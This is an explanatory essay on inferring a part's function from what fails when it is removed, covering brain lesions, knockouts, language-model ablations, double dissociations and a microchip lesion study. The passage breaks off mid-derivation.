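# Inferring what a part does from what breaks when it is removed: brain lesions, gene knockouts and the location of facts in language models

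## The inference from damage to function

One of the oldest ways to find out what a part of a system does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Physiologists did this with animal brains in the early nineteenth century, and neurologists later did something similar by studying patients with brain damage from illness or injury. Geneticists remove genes, and researchers who study large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, remove pieces of the network. Researchers in all these fields are tempted to conclude that if damaging part X disrupts function F, then X performs F in the undamaged system. This step is the localization inference, which assigns F to a particular part of the system.

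Much of neurology relies on the localization inference, but the inference is not valid as it stands, because its conclusion can be false even when the observation is true. Neurologists have long known this. The same problem now arises with language models, because engineers who want to correct a fact that a model has learned would like to know where in the network it is stored. Some of them use a relative of the removal experiment called causal tracing, in which they disturb a model's input and then restore parts of the computation.

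### Lesions, knockouts and ablations

A lesion is damage to brain tissue. In people it comes from strokes, wounds, disease or surgery, so researchers have to study whatever damage their patients happen to have. Occasionally that damage can be located precisely. UC San Diego's lecture slides *Studying the brain 1. Lesion and stimulation studies* describe the work of Tatsuji Inouye, an ophthalmologist who assessed the sight of Japanese soldiers wounded in the Russo-Japanese War so that the army could set their pensions. The Russians' new rifle fired a hard-jacketed bullet that pierced the skull without shattering, and Inouye could trace its path from the entry and exit wounds. He compared the site of the damage with the blind part of the visual field in 29 patients, and used the results to map the visual field onto the surface of the brain. Gordon Holmes drew a similar map from soldiers of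 the First World War, and a 1982 experiment on a monkey, which recorded brain activity rather than loss of sight, also found an orderly map. Nobody proposes giving up lesion studies, because they can produce results like these.

A knockout disables a gene, usually by deleting or altering DNA so that cells cannot make the gene's working product. Geneticists typically breed animals that lack the gene from conception and compare them with relatives that have it. A knockout is far more precise than a stroke, but the animal has grown up without the gene, and the rest of its body has had all that time to adjust.

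An ablation disables a component of a neural network by replacing its output, while the model runs, with zeros or with the component's average output over many inputs. The researcher can undo the ablation, repeat it thousands of times on the same input and be sure that every other learned number in the network is unchanged. Ablation therefore avoids most of the practical problems with lesions, but not the logical problem of inferring function from damage.

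### The missing premise

Written out, the localization inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the intact system, F takes place.
2. Removing or damaging X, and nothing besides X, disrupts F.
3. Therefore, X performs F.

The premises compare a system with X to one without it, but the conclusion is about what X does in the intact system. The inference therefore needs a further premise, which researchers seldom write down: a part whose removal disrupts F is a part that performs F. Few would accept this premise if it were stated so plainly. It holds only if the remaining parts keep working as they did before, so that the difference between the two systems is X's own contribution, and if that contribution was F itself rather than something F requires.

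A more plausible principle is that if X performs F, then damaging X will disrupt F. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attributed roughly this assumption to lesion researchers in 1999, in a passage that the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization* quotes and criticizes as overstated. The principle does not justify the reverse inference, from the disruption of F to the conclusion that X performs F. That would be reasoning from "if P, then Q" and Q to P, which logicians call affirming the consequent. The principle itself can also fail, because other parts may make up for the loss of X, which biologists call compensation.

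Even when the effect of damage is treated as evidence of function rather than proof, the evidence may be weak. Suppose a device has 100 parts, exactly one of which performs F, and removing any one of 20 parts, including the performer, would stop F. A part picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being the performer. If removing it stops F, the chance rises to 1 in 20. That is five times as high, but there is still a 95% chance that the part doesn't perform F. The strength of the evidence depends on how many other parts F needs, and removing a single part doesn't reveal that number.

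The second premise can fail too. In the 1870s and 1880s Hermann Munk removed small regions of animals' brains and located vision in the occipital lobe, at the back. David Ferrier, perhaps the leading neurologist of the period, found no blindness after lesions there, but did find it after lesions to the angular gyrus, further forward. According to the UC San Diego slides, Ferrier's angular gyrus lesions probably also cut into the fibres beneath, which conduct visual signals, and his occipital lesions probably left much of the lobe intact. But researchers could identify these errors only after they had settled on Munk's view. To know that a lesion removed X and nothing else, they already had to know a fair amount about where vision was located.

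### Broca's patient and Jackson's objection

The most famous use of the inference concerns speech. Around 1800 Franz Gall taught that every mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the skull bulges over the well-developed ones. Pierre Flourens challenged this by cutting away parts of animals' cerebral hemispheres. He reported that intelligence declined with the amount of tissue he removed, regardless of its location. Scientists came to regard Gall's doctrine, phrenology, as quackery, and for some decades its reputation discouraged attempts to localize mental abilities in the cortex.

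The French physician Paul Broca revived the idea in 1861 with a patient called Leborgne, who had lost articulate speech at about 30 but still understood what people told him and could do tasks that required intelligence. Leborgne came under Broca's care at 50, close to death, and the autopsy showed massive brain damage. Broca argued that the damage centred on the third frontal convolution, a fold on the side of the frontal lobe, and that it had begun there. He concluded that this fold was the centre for articulate speech.

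The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson accepted most of the facts but not the conclusion. In January 1874, he wrote in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain*, "To locate the damage which destroys speech and to locate speech are ..." He believed that speechless patients most often had damage in the back part of the left third frontal convolution. In his own experience, the damage always lay in the region of the corpus striatum, a structure deep in the hemisphere, and equally extensive damage on the right usually did not affect speech. However, he would not place speech in an area as small as Broca's, and he admitted exceptions. Some patients had lost speech after damage on the right, and others had kept it after damage to the usual region on the left, so that region was not necessary for speech in everyone.

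Jackson also asked what the patients had lost. He used "speech" to mean forming propositions, aloud or in one's head. His speechless patient cannot say or write "gold is yellow", but readily understands the sentence when someone else says it, and may swear when annoyed. Words must therefore survive somewhere in the brain. Jackson supposed that the right hemisphere serves the automatic use of words, and the left serves both automatic and voluntary use.

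Here he relies on the localization inference himself, at a larger scale. He infers that we speak with the left half of the brain from the fact that damage to it makes us speechless, though he almost at once calls this an imperfect way of putting it. His case for the right half starts instead from what patients can still do. It shows at most that the right half can support understanding after the left has failed, and leaves open what each half contributes in a healthy brain.

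The later history of Broca's area supports Jackson's point. The link between damage to the area and trouble with language has stood for a century and a half, although researchers still argue about the area's exact borders. Its function is less settled. By the 1970s researchers had recognized that patients with Broca's aphasia also have some difficulty with comprehension, and they redescribed the area as a centre for syntactic processing. Researchers have also proposed other functions.

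### A radio and its power supply

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory recalls using a radio to make this argument in his first paper, for an early meeting on cybernetics at the National Physical Laboratory. If a radio howls after someone removes a part, it does not follow that the part's function was to suppress howling.

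Gregory does not name the part, so suppose it is a resistor that holds down the gain of an amplifier, the factor by which the amplifier multiplies a signal, and that a little of the amplifier's output leaks back to its input. If the gain is 50 and 1 per cent of the output leaks back, each trip round the loop multiplies the leaked signal by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the signal dies away unheard. Without the resistor, the gain climbs to, say, 200. Each trip now multiplies the leaked signal by 2, so it grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output, and the set howls. The noise comes from the amplifier, which was there before the resistor was removed. Removing the resistor has produced what Gregory calls a modified total system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

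While the radio plays normally, the resistor determines how much the amplifier magnifies the signal. Someone who knew it only as a howl suppressor would not know this. The resistor does prevent the howl in the sense that the radio would howl without it, but a small leak also prevents it, as does anything else that keeps the loop factor below 1.

Gregory accepts that it is very broadly correct to place vision in one part of the brain and memory in another, but he objects to inferring what each part does by removing it. He raises the same objection to brain imaging, because seeing that a region is active during a task still leaves open what the region does.

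The howl in his example is a symptom that appears, but lesion studies more often deal with an ability that disappears. Removing the radio's power supply is a closer parallel, because it stops the music. The supply turns mains current into the steady voltage that the other parts need, whether or not the radio is tuned to a station. The music arrives as a broadcast signal, which the tuner selects, the amplifier strengthens and the loudspeaker turns into sound. Both premises of the localization inference are true here, since the intact radio plays music and removing only the power supply stops it. But the conclusion that the power supply produces the music is false, and one such counterexample is enough to show that the form of argument is invalid.

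The radio also helps to separate four claims that people run together when they call a part "responsible for" a function:

- *X is necessary for F* if F fails without X, under stated background conditions. The power supply is necessary for music in a set with no battery. Fit a battery, and it no longer is.
- *X contributes to F* if X makes F better or more likely in at least some conditions. One of two loudspeakers contributes to the sound, though the music goes on without it.
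- *X carries information used in F* if the state of X varies with something that F depends on and other parts respond to that state. The wire from the aerial carries the broadcast, but it selects no station.
- *X performs F* if X does the work that turns F's inputs into F's outputs. The tuner performs the selection of a station: many stations go in and one comes out.

X is sufficient for F if X alone ensures F under stated background conditions. A radio's tuner is sufficient for selecting a station only if the current and the incoming signal count as background.

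Removing X cleanly tests whether F depends on it. If F vanishes, X was necessary under the conditions of the test, and if F only gets worse, X contributed. Neither result shows whether X carried information, performed F itself or kept other parts running. Even if removing X changes nothing, X may still have been contributing to F, as the example of the second loudspeaker shows.

Removing a power supply stops everything, but even when removing a part stops only one function, that part may not have performed it. The UC San Diego slides give the example of a car that will not drive in reverse after somebody removes a part from under the bonnet. The part may have been a reverse engine, or it may only have connected that engine to the wheels or belonged to the controls that switch it on. The car may also have a single engine that drives it both ways, in which case there was never a reverse engine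 to remove. Neuropsychologists therefore look for double dissociations, pairs of lesions in which each spares the ability that the other impairs.

### Wimsatt's functional localization fallacies

The American philosopher of science William Wimsatt named this family of mistakes. In an article written mostly in 1970 and published in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), he states that when a system fails at a task because a part is missing, one cannot generally infer that the part's function is to accomplish the task. He credits Gregory and borrows a second example from him. A car engine sputters more severely the more spark plugs one removes, yet nobody thinks that spark plugs are there to prevent sputtering. The inference fails here even though the effect is graded, with more damage causing more deficit, which people often consider better evidence than a single loss.

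In the same article Wimsatt considers how one might measure the degree to which a part serves a purpose. The obvious measure is a difference between two probabilities:

$$D = P(\text{purpose attained} \mid X \text{ present}) - P(\text{purpose attained} \mid X \text{ absent})$$

D runs from −1, for a part that turns certain success into certain failure, to +1, for a part that does the reverse. He warns that removing X will not usually give the right value, because X has side connections to other parts, whose behaviour will change when it goes, and because the operation itself disturbs the system. Even a perfect estimate of D would not distinguish a part that performs a function from one that is only needed for it. The power supply of a reliable radio, for example, scores nearly +1 for playing music.

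Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, lists twenty rules of thumb that scientists use, often without noticing, when they explain a whole by its parts. He groups five of them as "functional localization fallacies". The first is the lesion inference, in which a scientist assumes that if a system stops doing something when a part is removed, doing that thing was the part's function. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, a forum summary of his lists, calls this "deficit reification". Wimsatt puts stimulation under the same heading, since what happens when a part is activated need not be its function. Following Gregory, he adds that a lesion may expose the function that suffers most visibly rather than the one for which the part matters most. The rest of the system may protect the more important function against disturbance, or the experimenter may never have tested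 it.

Another of the five is to assume that each part has one function and each function one part. According to Wimsatt, biologists were slow to find the region of haemoglobin that helps transport nitric oxide because they already knew that the molecule carries oxygen. He also objects to loose talk of "the gene for X", quoting the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained in 1916 that calling a trait the product of a hereditary factor means only that the trait is the factor's most conspicuous effect.

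Removal experiments can be useful despite these problems. Wimsatt thinks each of these inferences is a rule of thumb that works in simple enough systems and fails in systematic ways, so someone who understands how it works can often predict where it will fail.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, also uses the term "functional localization fallacy" more broadly, for concluding that the parts given by one way of dividing up a system are all that matters because that division is especially powerful or revealing. His main example comes from population genetics. Predicting evolution in a system of ten gene locations with two variants each takes 524,799 independent equations in the general case, but only ten if one assumes that the organisms' reproductive cells unite at random and that variants at different locations combine independently. Much of this simplicity comes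 from the assumptions, which hold only in some populations, but it can make the division into single genes look like nature's own and encourage the slogan that organisms are "nothing but bags of genes".

The error in the lesion inference is a mistake about what a part does, and it takes the division into parts for granted, whereas Wimsatt's broader fallacy is a mistake about the division itself. In practice the first encourages the second. Experiments that remove brain areas or disable model layers give results about those areas or layers. If the results are neat, the chosen parts start to look like the real ones, even where the function depends on a pattern that runs across several of them. For brains, genes and language models, the narrower error of treating the localization inference as valid without further evidence is more pressing, and it is the most useful sense of "functional localization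 fallacy". Papers on language models seldom use the name, though a number of them discuss the error.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs an estimate of how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. When researchers write that a model knows a fact, they have often measured a probability of this kind.

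The model has a vector at each token position, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long. It revises these vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two components. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect the word "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, which are numbers set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers have often proposed that a model stores facts in its MLP layers.

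Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is there already. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at a given position after layer *l* is

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $x_{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, $a_l$ the output of attention and $m_l$ the output of the MLP layer. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score $z_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

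$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

To ablate the MLP in layer 10, a researcher sets $m_{10}$ to zero, which removes it from the sum, or replaces it with its average. Every later layer then works on an input that it would not have had in the intact model, like the parts left behind in Gregory's radio.

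## What selective deficits show: patients, simulated networks and a microchip

A brain-damaged patient may fail a test because they are slow, tired or confused, but they would then fail most other tests too. Neuropsychologists therefore give more weight to a selective deficit, in which the patient fails one task and performs normally on another. This pattern, called a single dissociation, suggests that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain, and that the injury destroyed one and spared the other.

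### Two tasks and one shared resource

Damage to a single part that both tasks use can produce the same pattern. Suppose that task A needs 70 per cent of some resource, such as the working nerve cells in one region, and that task B needs 40 per cent of the same resource. An injury that leaves 50 per cent prevents A but not B. The patient seems to have lost a part dedicated to A, although no such part exists. The deficit is selective only because the injury left between 40 and 70 per cent of the resource. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, which also needs the knee but puts less demand on it.

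Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley's 1930 report that destroying any part of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze if the lesion covered more than 15 per cent of the cortex. Lesions of up to 50 per cent left the habit of running a simpler maze intact. A rat that had lost 30 per cent of its cortex would therefore show a single dissociation between the two mazes, but this would not be good evidence of a special centre for complex mazes.

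Researchers who study patients rarely know how much of a given mental process a task needs. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, points out that the argument from a single dissociation assumes the two tasks are roughly equal in difficulty. If one is harder, some patients will fail it and pass the other even though both tasks use the same process.

### The reverse pattern in a second patient

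The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy in 1955, when considering evidence that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision the more vulnerable. Teuber wanted evidence of a second lesion, somewhere else, that impaired touch and spared vision. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

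If both tasks draw on a single resource, and task A needs at least 70 per cent of it while task B needs less, any patient with enough for A also has enough for B. No patient could then pass A and fail B. Finding such a patient, as well as one who fails A and passes B, rules out the single-resource explanation.

The best-known example comes from research on memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he formed no lasting memories of new events but could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, whose left parietal lobe had been damaged by a head injury. KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new pairs of words normally. When Shallice first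 heard of the case, he told Warrington that it was "theoretically impossible". Many researchers then turned to models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for spoken words.

Real test scores are graded, and this makes the definition of a double dissociation trickier. In 1988 Shallice showed that two patients can seem to form one even though both have damage to a single shared resource. Suppose performance on task A holds up under modest damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily:

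| | Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 80% | 95 | 80 |
| Patient 2 | 20% | 5 | 20 |

Patient 1 does better on A than on B, and patient 2 does better on B than on A. But patient 1 beats patient 2 on both tasks, which is what one would expect from someone with milder damage to the same part. What rules out a single resource is a crossover between the patients, in which patient 1 beats patient 2 on A and patient 2 beats patient 1 on B. Let $f_A(r)$ and $f_B(r)$ be the scores that a patient with an amount $r$ of the resource achieves, and assume that more of the resource never makes a score worse. Then

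$$r_1 \ge r_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f_A(r_1) \ge f_A(r_2) \text{ and } f_B(r_1) \ge f_B(r_2)$$

so whichever patient has more of the resource does at least as well on both tasks, and the scores cannot cross.

Even with a crossover, neuropsychologists rely on two assumptions, described by Davies, when they infer the structure of the normal mind from patients. The first, subtractivity, is that damage can remove or impair components of the system but cannot add new ones, and that the rest works as before, as far as it can without the missing component. The second, universality, is that all healthy people have the same set of components. The test results of HM and KF bear on a single model of memory only if their memories had the same design before their injuries.

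Even with both assumptions in place, the two tasks may share all their parts. Suppose task A needs 70 per cent of part M and 40 per cent of part N, while task B needs 40 per cent of M and 70 per cent of N. An injury that leaves half of M breaks only A, and one that leaves half of N breaks only B. This is a clean double dissociation, even though both tasks use both parts. Shallice also pointed out that the brain may have no relevant boundary between the two lesion sites. One patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another at 15 degrees, and each sees well where the other is blind. They form a double dissociation, though both have damage to the same continuous map of the visual field.

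Teuber had written that one needed double dissociation for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to a region. By 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz was writing of the "logical insufficiency" of double dissociation.

### Farah and the assumption of local damage

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that neuropsychologists generally assume that the effects of damage are local, so that the undamaged components go on working as before. She called this the locality assumption and thought it probably false in general because, in her view, many units in the brain share the work of processing information and constantly influence one another.

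A small example shows how locality can fail. A network represents each thing by ten features, and a feature stays active only while at least three of the thing's other features support it. An animal has eight visual features, such as stripes, and two others, such as what it eats. A tool has four visual features and six others, mostly to do with its use. If a lesion destroys all the visual features, each of the animal's two remaining features has only one other to support it, so both become inactive. The tool's six remaining features have five others each and stay active. The network has lost all its information about animals, including facts unrelated to their looks, but it still has a fair amount about tools. It never had a separate store of knowledge about living things, and the units that represent the animal's diet are undamaged, but a neuropsychologist who assumed locality would conclude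 that the lesion had destroyed such a store.

Farah examined three dissociations: selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty in disengaging visual attention from one place to move it to another, and loss of overt face recognition, in which patients cannot recognize a familiar face but may still show signs of knowing it. For each, she used computational models to compare the conclusions that follow with and without the locality assumption, and argued that dropping it gave a more plausible account of the normal mind. She still believed that researchers could learn about the normal mind from brain damage, provided they started from different assumptions.

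Other researchers disputed Farah's conclusion more than her examples. The psychologist David Plaut, who also works with such networks, stated his objection in the title of his commentary, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). Strong modularity is the view that the mind consists of sealed-off components, each dedicated to one function. Another commentary, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), argued that many neuropsychologists already avoided assuming locality, and that one could give it up without accepting that the brain spreads each piece of knowledge over many units. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked in what sense Farah's simulations violated locality.

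Part of the difficulty is that "work as before" is ambiguous. In the example above, each surviving unit follows the same rule after the damage: it stays active if three others support it. But its input changes, and therefore so does its output. Locality holds if the phrase refers to the rule, but not if it refers to the output. The output matters for the localization inference because researchers observe behaviour, which depends on what the surviving parts do.

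Damage also has distant effects in living brains. When an injured region stops sending signals, undamaged regions that depended on its input can lose activity too. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this diaschisis. Researchers have only recently been able to chart such effects in living people, according to *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* (2022).

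### A double dissociation in a simulated reader

Plaut went on to publish the best-known simulation of a double dissociation. It concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. In 1981, Warrington described a patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain handles concrete and abstract words in separate components.

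Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that reads words by way of their meaning. Letter units feed intermediate units, which feed units that represent features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of wood". This pathway produces a rough version of the meaning. A loop from the meaning units to "clean-up" units and back then pulls the rough version towards the exact one. Concrete words have more features than abstract words, and their features tend to occur together, so the network learns to pull more strongly towards the meanings of concrete words.

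*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the effects of damaging this network. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. The first version of the meaning was poor, but the loop was strong enough to repair it for concrete words. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units did more harm to concrete words, which relied more on the loop. Yet the network has no component dedicated to either kind of word, and all its connections take part in reading both.

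The forward pathway and the loop correspond to parts M and N in the earlier example, since each kind of word depends more heavily on one of them. The network does have two parts with different jobs, one that makes a first guess and one that refines it, so a defender of modules could fairly say that the lesions revealed them. But a neuropsychologist with only the reading scores would have got their jobs wrong, inferring one part for concrete words and another for abstract words.

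Plaut also compared many random lesions of equal size. Damage to each pathway had a typical effect, but some lesions to that pathway produced the opposite deficit. Two patients with opposite symptoms could therefore have the same amount of damage to the same pathway, which complicates the arguments from single patients often made in this field.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler network, which had no intermediate units and so less room for a division of labour. They trained ten versions of it on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the hundred simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete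 words. Their criterion was lenient, because it counted any network that did worse on one kind of word than on the other and did not require the crossover that Shallice had shown to be necessary.

Davies describes a larger experiment from 2006 in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow set a stricter standard. They trained one network to produce English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. They counted performance as intact if it stayed at 95 per cent or more of the undamaged level and as impaired if it fell to 50 per cent or less. By this standard, 126 copies were intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, had already described such cases as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough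 copies of one mechanism, a few will show opposite deficits by chance.

### Second lesions that restore a function

These networks are small, and their wiring doesn't come from a brain. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated a network based on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They damaged elements of the network and measured how far activity fell throughout the system. Their rules for how activity spreads had already accounted for a variety of real lesion effects. They then applied each kind of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to brain structures to the results. Every kind, including double dissociation, readily produced wrong assignments.

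Damage that spreads along connections could make even a double dissociation misleading. Suppose structure C performs function F and gets most of its input from structure A, while D performs G and gets most of its input from B. Destroying A silences C, so F fails and G survives. Destroying B silences D, so G fails and F survives. The lesions produce a double dissociation, but it would be wrong to conclude that A performs F and B performs G.

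The same researchers had started from a stranger finding, the paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion improves a deficit that the first one caused. They modelled it in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (1999). The classic case comes from James Sprague's experiments on cats in the 1960s. A cat that had lost the visual cortex on the right side no longer turned towards things on its left. When Sprague then removed part of the midbrain on the left side, the cat turned towards them again.

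Competition between the two sides can explain this. Suppose the right midbrain has to reach an activity of 5 for the cat to turn left. It receives 6 units of excitation from the eyes and 4 from the right cortex, and the left midbrain subtracts 4:

- In the intact cat the activity is 6 + 4 − 4 = 6, and the cat turns.
- Without the right cortex it is 6 − 4 = 2, and the cat does not turn.
- Without the right cortex and the left midbrain it is 6, and the cat turns again.

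In this example, the right cortex just offsets an inhibiting signal from the other side, so it is necessary for turning left only while the left midbrain is intact. A researcher who had lesioned only the right cortex would have concluded that it performs the turn.

The effect does not require the brain to heal or rewire itself. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) reports it in a network of 19 artificial neurons whose connections stayed fixed. The simulated evolution that designed the network had added a feedback loop to cancel a disruptive input, when it could have deleted the input instead. Relearning may also contribute in living brains. In *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) simulated a deficit in repeating words that did not fully resolve over 100 trials, and found that a mild second lesion increased the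 model's capacity to learn from experience.

Young and colleagues proposed a more formal framework to replace the conventional inferences. Researchers should first define a function precisely enough to state it mathematically. They also need to know how the structures connect, although this is not enough on its own. Young and colleagues tested the framework on a simple network that could reproduce normal turning, the deficit after one lesion and the recovery after another. They used the effects of the lesions to work out, reliably and in detail, which structures contributed to which functions. For real brains, they recommended combining lesions with evidence from other methods. The framework worked on one simple network whose workings they knew, but this does not establish that it would work on a whole brain.

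Later researchers have used a measure from game theory, the Shapley value, for the same purpose, and *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) discusses this approach. A part's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it is added, taken over every order in which the system could be rebuilt part by part. In the cat example there are six orders. The right midbrain scores 5/6, the right cortex 1/3 and the left midbrain −1/6, and the negative score correctly marks the left midbrain as a hindrance. Calculating these scores requires the result of every combination of lesions, which means 8 combinations for three parts but more than a million for twenty, and patients' lesions do not cover them all. Like Wimsatt's D, the score cannot distinguish a part that performs a function from one that is only needed for it.

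### Several systems for one task

Lesions can also fail to reveal a part that performs the function. If two brain systems can each sustain a task, damage to either may leave performance normal, and only damage to both will abolish it. Neuroscientists call this arrangement degeneracy. A researcher who studies one lesion at a time will then find no region necessary for the task. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) treats a deficit that appears only after a particular combination of lesions as a hallmark of degeneracy.

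Reading aloud may be a case of this. The spelling of "pint" suggests that it rhymes with "mint", so readers have to learn its pronunciation individually. In one family of models, readers can get from print to sound directly or by way of the word's meaning, and either route can learn irregular words. Some patients with an impaired grasp of meaning misread words like "pint", but others read them normally. Plaut and his colleagues proposed that these patients had relied on the two routes to different degrees before their injury. The psychologist Max Coltheart called this circular, because researchers usually have no independent evidence of how a patient read beforehand. If Plaut's group is right, the same lesion can affect two people differently even if they read equally well before it, which is a problem for universality.

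Compensation can further complicate the inference from deficit to function if preserving one ability impairs another. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) suggests that some double dissociations may arise this way when a damaged brain reorganizes.

### Donkey Kong on a damaged microchip

Researchers can seldom check their conclusions about brains against the truth, but they can do so with an electronic device. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, used a simple electrical system to examine double dissociation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a more complicated device, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in early home computers and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari video game console.

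Another team had already taken real chips apart, dissolving their casings in hot sulphuric acid, photographing the silicon under a microscope and working out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The result was a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal. They disabled each transistor in turn and recorded whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame of each game:

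| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44.4% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip went on sale in 1975 and Donkey Kong dates from 1981, so nobody could have designed a transistor for the game. Yet the localization inference implies that a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong performs some function specific to it. That transistor and one whose loss stops only Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation, with lesions in different places, no recovery and no differences between individuals.

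The transistors do something much simpler. The processor fetches instructions from memory one at a time and carries them out, for example by adding two numbers, and each transistor belongs to a small circuit that helps with such steps. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame. If a transistor in the circuit for that instruction fails, only Donkey Kong will fail to start. The transistor does the same job in every program that uses the instruction, and it seems specific to Donkey Kong only because of which other games the researchers tried. If a fourth game needed the same instruction, that game would fail too, and the transistor would no longer count as a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording therefore doubted that their results would carry over to other games.

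Two details of the experiment limit what it shows, and similar limits apply to much lesion research. Disabling a transistor meant forcing it permanently on, which differs from removing it because a stuck transistor can disrupt those around it as well as failing to switch. The test also covered only the start of each game, because the simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play and lacked the hardware for the controls. A transistor that "had no effect" might have mattered later in the game.

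A chip is also a poor model of a brain, and Jonas and Kording list many of the differences. Neurons are noisy, slow and far more varied than transistors. They typically have far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale. Brains have redundancy and can recover from damage. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Large mammalian brains also have much more functional specialization, so there is more for a lesion study to find.

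One could go further and object that the processor's transistors are the wrong place to look for Donkey Kong. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and it plays Donkey Kong because it runs a program stored outside it. Damaging the memory that holds the program might well give sensible results. Brains have no clean division between a processor and its programs, so the chip may make the localization inference look worse than it is.

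Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can reach every part of it. They also believe they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, while they damaged it. The chip is enough to show that even flawless lesions with perfectly selective effects can suggest functions that do not exist, but it provides little evidence of how often the same mistake occurs in brains.

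### The case for lesion evidence

Many neuroscientists still value lesions because they can help test whether a task depends on a brain region, which imaging alone cannot do. Imaging shows which regions become more active during a task, but that activity may only accompany the task. Fellows gives the example of a gambler deciding how much to stake at blackjack while his heart pounds and his palms sweat. A region that becomes more active in the scanner may help with the decision, or it may control the heart. If patients with damage to that region decide normally but their hearts no longer race, the region was not necessary for the decision.

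The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that inferences from dissociations are better justified than inferences from imaging. The microchip offers some support for this too. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it.

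Evidence of necessity from patients also has weaknesses. Fellows notes that if people with frontal lobe damage are impulsive, the damage may have made them so, or impulsive people may have more of the accidents that cause such damage. She recommends studying groups of patients, which helps to separate the effect of the lesion from one person's peculiarities and from the cause of the injury. Studying groups also offers some protection against being misled by rare cases like those in Plaut's network.

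The other defence concerns theories of the mind more than places in the brain. Davies argues that neuropsychologists reason as other scientists do, by asking which available theory best explains the evidence, and that they never needed double dissociation to be a valid rule of inference. The older model could not easily explain KF's case and a model with two routes could, although the case did not prove that long-term memory has a route of its own.

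Davies puts the point in terms of probability. Let $T_1$ be the theory that one mechanism handles two tasks, $T_2$ the theory that two mechanisms do, and $D$ the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

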